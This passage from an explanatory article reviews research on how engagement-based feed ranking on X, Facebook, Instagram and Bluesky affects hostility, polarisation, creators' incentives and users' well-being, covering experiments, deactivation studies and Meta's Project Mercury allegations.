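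For each person, the researchers ranked the 19 values by personal importance and again by how strongly X's "For You" feed amplified posts expressing them. They measured how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order and 0 means no relation. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average score of 0.30. The posts X amplified from those accounts scored −0.15. The feed favoured posts that fitted people's values less well, even among accounts they had chosen to follow.

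The researchers also recorded what participants did on X for the next 24 hours:

| Agreement with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts amplified by X | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Likes and reposts fitted people's values fairly well, so a ranking trained only on those would probably have done better. Replies fitted them less well, especially among Democrats. Replies made up 6.8% of recorded actions, but Twitter's published code from 2023 gave a reply up to 27 times the weight of a like. At that maximum weight, and with every other action counted as one like, replies would make up about two-thirds of the weighted total.

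This explanation fits the data, but the study did not test it directly. The researchers could label engagement records from only 149 participants, covering 961 actions. About 65 of those actions (6.8%) were replies, too few to say much about how either party uses them. Epstein and colleagues call for a causal test. Another possible explanation is that the posts with the most engagement across X expressed values closer to those of Republicans, so popularity alone would give Democrats posts that matched their values less well.

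A second study by the same team again found a poor match for Democrats, at −0.20, but a slightly positive one for Republicans, at 0.04. This counts against the claim that ranking by engagement works against everybody's values. A post can also conflict with a reader's values without being divisive. For example, a calm defence of tradition would score badly for a reader who cares little about tradition. Although the researchers measured values rather than anger, 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes the results as evidence about ragebait, meaning posts written to make people angry.

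X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, nevertheless wrote in a response quoted by 404 Media that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of ragebait in people's feeds, and that X knew angry replies were making people see more of it. X had since given the predictor 15 times as much weight on friends' posts, which Bier credited with cutting ragebait by an order of magnitude. Bier's account is not a published experiment, but if it is right, X removed much of the problem by changing how it counted one kind of engagement, while still ranking by engagement.

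### How a hostile post spreads

The parking complaint from the worked example of X's formula shows how replies to one post can raise the scores of later ones. Its score was 0.20, of which 0.15 came from a predicted 3% chance of a reply. Suppose the post starts an argument. The replies become part of the model's training data, and after the next round of training, the model may predict a 4% chance of a reply for similar posts and similar readers. The reply term would then rise to 0.20 and the total to 0.25.

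When posts that draw replies score higher, more people see them, and some of those people also reply. The model then gets more examples of how people respond to arguments about parking, and fewer of how they respond to the holiday photo that dropped down the feed. A friendly question about where to find a good plumber could spread in the same way. Hostile posts benefit when they draw replies more reliably than friendly ones and when replies carry a large weight in the score.

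Very active users add a second push. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, studied this with a ranked list of news articles, each placed on a five-point scale from extreme left to extreme right. A reader clicks on one article and can then "highlight" it, which stands for liking or sharing. The ranking adds up popularity as follows:

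popularity gained = 1 for a click, or 1 + η for a click with a highlight

The company chooses η, the reward for active engagement. When η is 0, only clicks count, and when η is 100, a highlighted click counts as much as 101 ordinary clicks.

In a hypothetical group of 100 readers, 80 are moderates who click on a moderate article, and 5% of them highlight it. The other 20 have extreme views and click on an extreme article, and 25% of them highlight it. The extreme article gets more highlights than the moderate one (5 versus 4), even though it gets fewer clicks (20 versus 80).

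| Reward for a highlight (η) | Moderate article | Extreme article |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 |
| 10 | 120 | 70 |
| 100 | 480 | 520 |

With a large enough reward for highlights, one extra highlight outweighs 60 extra clicks, and the extreme article goes to the top. People are more likely to click on whatever comes first, so some moderates now read the extreme article too, and their clicks help keep it there. The average reader now reads more extreme content, even though no reader has become more extreme.

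Personalisation strengthens the effect. In the model's most personalised setting, left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers each have their own list, and clicks from the other groups do not count. Articles from the extreme right no longer have to compete for clicks from the centre and left. They compete mainly with moderate right-wing articles, whose readers highlight less. The same happens on the left, so the left-wing and right-wing lists move apart.

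D'Ignazi and colleagues tested the mechanism from an earlier theoretical model on people recruited online. In a first experiment, participants clicked more on higher-ranked articles, preferred articles close to their own views, and highlighted more if their views were extreme, as the model assumes. The researchers used these measurements to run 1,000 simulations of each setting, with 250 artificial readers in each.

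A second experiment with real participants compared a neutral ranking with one that combined strong personalisation with a large reward for highlights. Under the second ranking, people read more extreme articles, and left-wing and right-wing readers differed more in what they read. The experiment changed both features together, so only the simulations can separate their effects. It also measured clicks, not opinions. The neutral ranking still ordered articles by popularity, which suggests that using behaviour to rank posts is less of a problem than giving the most weight to the actions that a small, unrepresentative group takes most often.

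### What creators supply in response

All of these studies looked only at how platforms ranked existing posts. But publishers and politicians also adapt their content to what spreads, and some run their own A/B tests. The news site Upworthy became famous in the early 2010s for testing several headlines for each story and keeping the one that drew the most clicks.

Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed these tests in a 2023 paper, *Negativity drives online news consumption*. Their data covered more than 22,000 experiments and about 105,000 versions of stories, which people saw 370 million times and clicked on 5.7 million times. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it. Because the competing headlines led to the same story, the difference in clicks came from the wording.

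The effect is small in any one test. The average click rate was about 1.5%, so one more negative word would raise it by less than 0.04 percentage points. Each version had an average of about 3,500 views, which gives a standard error of about 0.29 points for the difference between two headlines. A headline with one extra negative word would therefore win about 55% of the time, and an editor would see no pattern from week to week. Over thousands of tests, the site would still drift towards negative headlines, much as many small launches move a product towards the metric used to choose them.

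A headline can be negative without being divisive. A sad headline about an illness, for example, does not set people against each other. The Upworthy tests show that choosing headlines by clicks can favour gloomier wording, but they give less support to the idea that it favours anger at political opponents. Clicks also differ from replies, which people use to argue.

Facebook is the best-known case of a platform changing its metric and creators adapting to it. In January 2018 it announced that its News Feed would prioritise "meaningful social interactions", chiefly between friends and family. The company presented the change as good for users, who it thought were watching too many videos passively, and warned that time spent might fall. Documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reporters Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described in 2021 showed that the company also made the change because it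 was worried that people were commenting and sharing less.

The new metric gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment. It then multiplied these points according to how close the two people were. D'Ignazi and colleagues suggest that the change can be read as raising both the reward for active engagement and the degree of personalisation, which their second experiment tested together.

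The formula gave comments in a quarrel the same thirty points as comments in a conversation between friends, where a high score makes more sense. Jonah Peretti, then chief executive of the media company BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that the change was rewarding divisive material. His example was a BuzzFeed list about things white people say, which had drawn thousands of angry comments. Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage. In Poland, one party's social media team told the company that the new ranking had led it to go from an even split between positive and negative posts to 80% negative.

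Facebook later stopped boosting posts about politics and health based on how widely it predicted they would be reshared. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the *Washington Post* reported in 2021 that the angry-face reaction had once counted as much as five likes in the formula, but that Facebook had reduced its value and then set it to zero in September 2020. By then, the company's data scientists had found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation and toxic content.

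Facebook, the company now called Meta, denied that its ranking had divided society. A spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. His point addresses the claim about people's attitudes, but not the narrower complaint from publishers and political parties that the metric had changed what they posted.

The parties' complaint is credible because it came from people describing their own decisions, and some of them would have preferred to post something else. But it is weak evidence of the size of the effect, because Facebook made the change everywhere and left no comparable group of creators on the old metric. Parties may also have had other reasons to become more negative, and it is convenient for them to blame an algorithm.

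The mix of posts on a platform can easily shift for reasons unrelated to ranking. Brady and colleagues compared Bluesky users who joined before September 2024 with those who joined later. The newcomers' posts scored higher for moral outrage (0.269 against 0.244 on a scale from 0 to 1) but did not differ in toxicity. Someone comparing Bluesky before and after that autumn might have mistaken the effect of these new members for a change in ranking.

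### Why an ordinary A/B test misses the change in supply

An A/B test can show how a new formula changes which posts users see, but not how creators respond, because both groups see posts by the same creators.

Suppose 10% of all posts are hostile and the old ranking shows them in that proportion. The company tests a new ranking, which shows hostile posts 1.2 times as often, on 1% of users. If a newspaper's readers are spread evenly across the platform, its hostile posts gain 20% more reach among that 1% but only 0.2% overall, which is too little for an editor to notice. After the launch, the gain is 20% across the whole platform, and editors who follow their traffic figures have a reason to publish more hostile posts. Suppose hostile posts then double to 20% of all posts.

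| | Old ranking | New ranking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the test | 10% hostile | 12% hostile | 2 points |
| After launch, once creators have adapted | 20% hostile | 24% hostile | 4 points |

The test predicts that the hostile share of feeds will rise from 10% to 12%, but it rises to 24%. Keeping some users on the old ranking as a holdback would not reveal the error, because they also see the new supply of posts. Comparing the two groups would show a difference of 4 percentage points, when the true change is 14. The old ranking now looks almost as bad as the new one, and the company might conclude that its users and creators are simply becoming angrier.

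Most of the research has the same problem. When Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one in 2023, the tweets in both came from people who had spent years learning what spread. The ranking had also influenced which accounts people followed by showing them some and not others. If those effects made the chronological feed more hostile, the comparison understates how much engagement ranking had contributed to the hostility. The Bluesky experiment had 2,000 participants, too few for anyone writing on the network to notice what the participants' feeds favoured.

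A test on a sample of users can also underestimate a change's benefits. If X's new weighting of replies from friends did make ragebait less profitable, people who write it for a living should eventually write less, and such a test would have underestimated the improvement. For the same reason, a test that shows no effect on hostile content may have missed a large increase or decrease.

To measure how a ranking formula changes what creators post, a company has to change the incentives for whole groups of creators. It could launch a new formula in randomly chosen countries or languages and wait long enough for publishers to respond. Few creators write for readers in both Poland and Japan, for example, so users with the new formula and users without it would mostly see posts from different creators. But a test across 30 countries has only 30 units to compare, while an ordinary test has millions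 of users, so elections or news events in a few countries could obscure the effect. The test would also take months, while the usual one gives a result in two weeks.

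## What engagement-ranked feeds do to the people who read them

Even if ranking makes political feeds angrier, the largest experiment on the question found no sign that readers grow calmer without it. Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let a team of outside academics work with its own researchers to alter the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. In one of that project's experiments, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a randomly chosen group to a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December and left the rest on the usual ranked one. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

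### Taking the ranking away on Facebook

Participants given a chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on Facebook than those with the ranked feed. The ranked group spent 73% more time a day than the average American user, because the volunteers were heavy users to begin with, while the chronological group spent 37% more than the average. The chronological group also liked, commented and reshared less. Some of the time went to competitors. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that time spent on TikTok rose by 36% and on YouTube by 20%.

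The chronological feed also changed what people saw. It cut uncivil content on Facebook by almost half, which fits the audits of Twitter and Bluesky, but it showed more political content and raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the total, and posts from sources on the other political side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. People saw more from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences.

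None of this detectably changed participants' politics. Guess and colleagues measured affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Someone who rates their own party 80 and the other party 25 on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 has a gap of 55. Three months of chronological order did not significantly change that gap, how far apart people were on policy issues, what they knew about the campaign or whether they voted.

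Other experiments in the project changed something else about Facebook and came out much the same way:

| Change | Length | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 3 months | None detected |
| No reshared posts | 3 months | None detected, but some loss of news knowledge |
| A third less content from like-minded sources | 3 months | None detected |
| About 70% less content from untrustworthy sources | Several months | None detected |
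| No political ads | 6 weeks | None detected |
| Account deactivated | 6 weeks | Affective polarisation 0.03 standard deviations lower, not significant |

These tests were large and carefully designed. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* covers 23,377 users and eight attitude measures chosen in advance. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) draws on more than 60,000 users across the two platforms. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) found no effect even among people who had been seeing the most content from untrustworthy sources.

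The deactivation row is the most informative, because people who leave Facebook escape any effect its feed might have on them. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in affective polarisation over six weeks ran from zero to 0.062 standard deviations. A change of ranking is unlikely to reduce polarisation by more than that over the same period, unless some parts of Facebook raise it while others lower it.

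The results are weaker evidence against slow effects. Participants had used ranked feeds for years before going without them for the three-month experiment, which took place during a bitter campaign when few people were open to persuasion. Their friends kept the ranked feed, so it still influenced which posts those friends saw and shared.

People drew very different conclusions from the same papers. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) presented the first four papers as further evidence that its platforms alone do little to polarise people. Talia Stroud, who led the academics with Joshua Tucker, replied that the papers "don't support all of those statements", according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views*. A staff member at *Science*, which published three of the four, wrote to Meta that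 its algorithms seemed to be an important part of what keeps people divided, but the attitude results do not support that either.

Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to observe its work, called the studies rigorous and transparent, but also wrote that Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers". A misinformation researcher warned in a commentary on the 2026 results, *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), that platforms might use such findings to clear themselves of blame.

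### Facebook changed its ranking during the experiment

After the election, Facebook introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, many meant to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. These measures altered the ranked feed that served as the experiment's control, but Guess and colleagues did not report them. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate set of Facebook data to estimate the effect of the changes. They found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% from 3 November.

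By a rough calculation, the correction could shrink the ranked feed's reduction in untrustworthy content from 41% to 22%. If the chronological feed showed people 100 untrustworthy posts, the ranked feed showed 40.9% fewer, or about 59. If the emergency measures had removed 24% of the untrustworthy posts the ranked feed would otherwise have shown, the normal number would have been 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78, which is still 22% fewer than in the chronological feed.

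The right correction could be smaller, because the fall that Bagchi and colleagues measured overlapped with only about the last seven weeks of a three-month experiment. It could also be larger, because false claims about the election were probably multiplying at the time and the share might have risen without the measures. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently.

Courthouse News reported that *Science* published the criticism with an editorial and a letter of reply from the original team. Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in their paper that the results might have differed if they had switched people to a feed with another ranking system. Bagchi and colleagues object instead that the feed used for comparison was changing.

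The objection most weakens the claim that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation. It weakens the finding on polarisation less, since people with the chronological feed ended the study with much the same attitudes as people with the ranked one. But the ranked feed was unusually clean for several weeks, so the experiment can't show how a chronological feed would have compared with the feed Facebook runs in a normal month.

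### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Everyone in the Meta experiment had used a ranked feed beforehand, so it could only test the effect of turning ranking off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effect of turning it on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, they recruited 4,965 active American users of X through a survey company, randomly assigned them to either the ranked "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, and paid them to use that feed for about seven weeks. X had no part in the study.

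Before the experiment began, 3,759 of the participants were using the ranked feed, which is the default, and 1,206 had chosen the chronological one. Comparing the chronological-feed users who moved to the ranked feed with those who stayed gives the effect of switching the algorithm on. Comparing the ranked-feed users who moved to the chronological feed with those who stayed gives the effect of switching it off. The table shows both effects in standard deviations, with an asterisk where the effect is significant at the 5% level.

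| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that the investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| All attitudes to policy and current news | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
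| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right. For example, they became 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching it off did not move opinions back. The switch-off comparison had three times as many participants, so a small sample does not explain this. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of switching off on all attitudes, calculated from the published figures, runs from about −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a shift back of 0.12.

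Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. X's ranking gave more space to conservative posts and political activists, and people who switched to it began to follow some of the accounts they saw there. At the end of the study, 11.7% of those who had switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account in the researchers' data, against 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. If those who switched had gone back to the chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts. Part of the ranking's influence therefore remains when someone who has spent years on a ranked feed turns it off.

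This may be why the Meta experiment found no effect, although nobody has tested the explanation on Facebook. A rival explanation is that people who had actively chosen a chronological feed reacted differently to the same posts. They were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for the differences they could observe, but they could not adjust for traits such as a wish for control.

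The rightward shift in opinion shows that the choice of ranking can change what people think about current events without their asking for it, and that an ordinary user can't undo the change by returning to the old setting. The effects came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. The shift is hard to count as a harm in itself, since its political direction doesn't make it harmful.

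It is less clear how much of this comes from optimising for engagement. The posts in the ranked feed had several times as many likes and comments as those in the chronological feed, so the ranking evidently gave popularity a lot of weight. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may depend on what a platform's owner wants. The study took place after Elon Musk bought the company, but earlier research had found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing politics before then.

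### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between two whole feeds changes hundreds of things at once, but in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one. They recruited 1,256 American X users in the summer of 2024 and had them install a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. The extension left every feed unchanged for three days, then changed the order of posts for only some participants over the next seven.

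In one experiment, the extension pushed all such posts further down the feed. In the other, it moved more of them up, choosing posts that agreed with the reader's politics. The control groups kept X's usual ranking.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt about two degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-degree thermometer, and people who saw more felt colder by about the same amount. In short surveys inside the feed, people also reported more anger and sadness when they had just seen hostile posts. The effect on feelings towards the other party is comparable to about three years of change in affective polarisation across the United States, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

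The comparison with three years makes two degrees sound larger than it is. The three-year rise in national polarisation was slow and has lasted, while Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings after only one week. The shift could fade in days, or it could grow if the exposure continued. Participants also knew that the software they had installed would alter their feeds, though they did not choose the direction of the change.

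The experiment that pushed hostile posts down is more relevant for judging real platforms, because its control group saw X's actual feed. It shows that a company could have offered a ranked feed that left people feeling less hostile towards their opponents. Compared with that alternative, the feed X chose made readers worse off by about two degrees. The experiment did not test whether X's feed was also worse than a chronological one.

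### How the results fit together

Piccardi and colleagues' result and the null result on Facebook can both be right, although one outside expert consulted by Science Media Centre Spain read the first as a direct challenge to the second. Chronological order on Facebook removed almost half the uncivil content but added politics and untrustworthy sources. If incivility and more political content both make people more hostile, these changes could have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues pushed hostile posts down without also increasing the amount of politics in people's feeds.

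The platforms also differ in how much political content they show. Posts with links to political news made up 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook during the 2020 election, while nearly half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected on X were political. The Facebook figure excludes political posts without a news link, but the gap is still wide enough to matter. A new ranking on Facebook mostly reorders non-political posts, such as family photographs and group notices.

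Piccardi and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with those of Gauthier and colleagues, since both studied X. Piccardi and colleagues found that one week of altered ranking changed feelings towards the other party, but Gauthier and colleagues found no such change after seven weeks of X's own algorithm. The confidence interval for the null result excludes effects larger than about 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. If we assume that individual thermometer ratings have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the two-degree shift that Piccardi and colleagues found equals 0.1 standard deviations.

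Part of the answer may be that Gauthier and colleagues combined affective polarisation with partisanship, which rarely changes in a few weeks. A more important difference is how much the interventions changed what people saw. Demoting every post that a language model labels hostile is a drastic change, whereas the ranked and chronological feeds on X both contain plenty of hostile posts. In the audit of Twitter, ranking made political tweets only modestly more hostile to the other side. On this reading, hostile posts do affect their readers, but a chronological feed removes too few of them to detectably change how people feel about the other party.

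Results also depend on which outcomes a study measures. Gauthier and colleagues found effects on opinions about events but none on partisanship, perhaps because views about a current war or a criminal investigation are newer than party loyalties and change more easily. Guess and colleagues measured opinions on issues, but only in people who were leaving a ranked feed.

All three experiments were short compared with the years that people spend on these services. If ranking raised polarisation by 0.01 standard deviations a month and the effect accumulated, it would reach 0.03 after three months, about the margin of error in the Facebook deactivation experiment. After five years it would reach 0.6, which is very large. Effects could just as well level off after a few weeks, and none of these studies can distinguish between the two possibilities, though researchers have since run one six-month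 test of alternative rankings.

### What happens to people who leave

Polarisation harms society more than it harms the person who feels it. The best evidence on users' own well-being comes from experiments that paid people to stay off a platform. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) asked 2,844 American Facebook users in autumn 2018 how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, then paid a randomly chosen group to do it. Those who left spent less time online and more with friends and family, knew less about the news, and became less politically polarised. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations.

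The project with Meta repeated this in 2020 with far more people. Researchers paid the deactivation group $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election, and the control group $25 to stay off for only the first week. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) reported that, by the end, people who had left Facebook scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041, which was not significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested.

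An improvement of 0.060 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. That is a small benefit for six weeks of abstinence, though a loss of that size across hundreds of millions of users would still be large in total. Leaving may also help some people more than the average suggests. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, but the researchers looked at many groups, so at least one was likely to stand out by chance.

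A French experiment during the 2022 presidential election produced a similar figure. In *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, Arceneaux and colleagues found that people who deactivated Facebook had slightly higher well-being. When they combined their result with those of earlier studies, the estimated improvement was 0.05 standard deviations, which chance alone was unlikely to explain.

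The effects of quitting Facebook are consistent in direction but small. The main weakness of the evidence is that people know whether they have quit, and many have read that quitting is good for them, so some may report feeling better because they expect to. Recruiting more participants would not fix this. The participants also had to be willing to leave for the money on offer, which excludes those who value Facebook most and might have been miserable without it.

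### Project Mercury

Meta had run a similar experiment, which became public in November 2025 when a law firm representing American school districts filed newly unredacted documents in a lawsuit against Meta and other platforms. According to the filing, Meta began "Project Mercury" in late 2019 to study how its apps affected polarisation, news consumption, well-being and daily social life, as Newsio's *Meta halted internal research suggesting social media harm, court filing alleges* (2025) reports. Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen and had people stop using Facebook for a week.

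According to internal documents quoted in the filing, these people reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The plaintiffs allege that Meta then called off further work and declared internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings, as Horwitz (2025) reports in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*. They say that one member of staff insisted the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and that another compared keeping quiet to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. They also say that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

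Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and accused the plaintiffs of relying on "cherrypicked quotes". Firstpost reported his fuller explanation, which was that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them had felt better when they stopped using it.

That objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to the published deactivation experiments, including the one Meta's researchers helped run in the same year. Meta may have stopped Mercury because of expectation effects, but it still took part in a larger experiment with the same weakness. It also let the academics publish an unfavourable result from that experiment in 2025. Both decisions count against the idea that Meta suppressed every finding of this kind.

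The filing is one side's argument in a lawsuit, and the underlying documents were not public when the plaintiffs made it. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), Meta moved to strike the documents, and Stone said the company objected to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal, not to unsealing any of it. This later version of the Reuters story limits the finding to Facebook, while the first version also included Instagram. Without the number of participants or the size of the effects, Mercury adds little to the published experiments on well-being. It is more useful as evidence of how a company may treat an unwelcome result. More recently unredacted documents in Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* describe Meta rejecting other internal efforts to study teenagers' health.

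### Why leaving a platform does not test its ranking

Someone who deactivates Facebook loses the ranked feed, but also friends' photographs, group chats, event invitations, advertisements and a reason to check their phone. Any of these losses could affect well-being.

A deactivation experiment can't show whether ranking makes Facebook more or less harmful, because nobody in it uses a chronological Facebook. Suppose that using Facebook for six weeks lowers well-being by 0.06 standard deviations. A chronological Facebook might lower it by the same amount if the harm comes from comparing one's life with other people's. It might lower it by only 0.02 if ranking makes those comparisons more frequent or more painful, or by 0.10 if ranking mostly spares people posts that bore or upset them. A deactivation experiment would produce the same result in all three cases.

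To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers have to change the ranking while keeping people on the platform. Gauthier and colleagues did this on X and found no significant effect on well-being from switching the ranked feed on or off. The confidence interval for switching it off makes an improvement of more than about 0.03 standard deviations unlikely, so leaving the ranked feed for seven weeks probably improved well-being less than leaving Facebook did. The result for switching it on is less informative because it is compatible with a loss of up to 0.10 standard deviations.

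These participants were about 50 years old on average, and people use X largely for news. The result is therefore weak evidence about 15-year-olds on Instagram, who are the focus of much of the public concern. The filing that revealed Project Mercury alleges that Meta knew optimising its products for teenagers' engagement led to serving them more harmful content, and optimised for it anyway. Stone disputed the plaintiffs' claims.

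In August 2026, lawyers for 29 states showed internal documents to a jury in Oakland, California (MLex, 2026). According to the states, the documents showed that teenagers on Instagram were more likely than adults to see harmful content. But teenagers follow different accounts and search for different things, so a comparison between age groups can't show how much of the difference comes from ranking. An experiment could show this by giving some teenagers a different ranking and measuring both what they saw and how they felt.

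## What happens when a safer version lowers engagement

A/B tests sometimes show that people use a safer version of a product less, and the company then has to decide whether safety or engagement matters more. How often it faces this choice depends on how closely harmful content and engagement are linked. Outside researchers have measured this link with browser extensions, which change what people see on a platform without the company's cooperation.

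### Hiding toxic posts

For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 American users in the summer of 2022, mostly through Twitter ads, and had them install a browser extension on their computers. For two weeks the extension only recorded their activity. For the next six weeks it hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 391 of them, chosen at random. Software estimated what share of people would call each text toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion, and the extension hid anything that scored above 30%. The posts below moved up to fill the gaps. The researchers did not tell participants what the extension was hiding.

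The extension hid only 7% of posts, comments and replies, but this cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

| Outcome | Effect of hiding toxic content |
|---|---|
| Engagement index, all three platforms | −0.054 standard deviations |
| Time on Facebook | −1.3 minutes a day (−9%) |
| Ads seen on Facebook | −2.3 a day (−27%) |
| Ads seen on Twitter | −0.5 a day (−6%) |
| Time on 38 other websites | +1.8 minutes a day (+22%) |
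| Toxicity of the user's own Facebook posts and comments | −30% |
| Toxicity of the user's own Twitter posts and comments | −25% |

Facebook ads in the United States cost about $6.72 per thousand views in 2022. At that price, showing each user 2.3 fewer ads a day would cost the company about 1.5 cents per user per day, or $5.60 a year. Across 100 million users, it would lose about $560 million a year. This extrapolation is rough because the participants were heavy desktop users, and advertisers might pay more to appear in a cleaner feed.

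Participants spent more time on other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. A platform that hides toxic posts when others don't therefore loses some of its users' time to competitors. If every platform hid them, each company might lose less, because users would have fewer places to find such posts. The shift to other sites supports the tendency reading, because it means a company can put itself at a competitive disadvantage by making its feed less hostile.

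The fall in engagement might have come from disturbing a carefully chosen feed rather than from removing toxicity. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues point out, however, that when Meta's election project reduced content from like-minded sources, people spent as much time on Facebook as before. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, they showed some participants more toxic posts than others. Those shown more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points (18%) more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing by doing so.

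The survey also measured how much participants would need to be paid to read similar posts again. They seemed to want more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one, though the evidence was only suggestive. Swearing made no significant difference to the amount they wanted. Participants found the post with swearing more entertaining than a milder version, and the hateful post less entertaining. A filter that treats both as toxic will therefore remove some posts people enjoy, along with some they click on but dislike.

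*A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) explains why advertising could lead a company to keep hostile posts. As an invented example, suppose a feed without hostile posts is worth $10 a month to a user who spends 30 hours on it. Adding hostile posts lowers its value to $9 but raises the time to 33 hours. A service that earns 20 cents an hour from ads makes $6.00 from the calmer feed and $6.60 from the hostile one. A service that sells subscriptions could charge up to $10 for the calmer feed but only $9 for the hostile one, so it would prefer the calmer feed. Subscriptions may not remove the incentive if people pay mainly because their friends are on the service.

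It is less certain that hiding toxic posts helps the reader. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, used a similar extension on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and measured symptoms of anxiety and depression in 664 people. Hiding toxic posts worsened symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations, raised the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by 12 percentage points, and increased reported loneliness. Hiding the same amount of non-toxic content had no effect, so having less to read does not explain the result.

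The researchers suggest that hostile posts often come from friends or political allies, and that hiding them cuts people off from what those around them are arguing about. The effect was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users and fewer from big accounts, which supports this explanation. But the sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.25. An effect of 0.15 would be more than twice the benefit of leaving Facebook for six weeks, which is surprising for a change that users barely noticed. The finding needs to be replicated before a company relies on it. Still, it shows why a fall in engagement after a safety change can mean that users have lost something they valued.

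### Five alternative rankings

Instead of hiding posts, which leaves people with less to read, a company can reorder a feed or replace some of its posts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of doing this with 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit during and after the 2024 US presidential election. An extension applied one of the five rankings to all three platforms or, for the control group, kept the usual order. The study ran for six months, far longer than earlier experiments of this kind.

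| Ranking | What it did | Effect on affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | Not significant |
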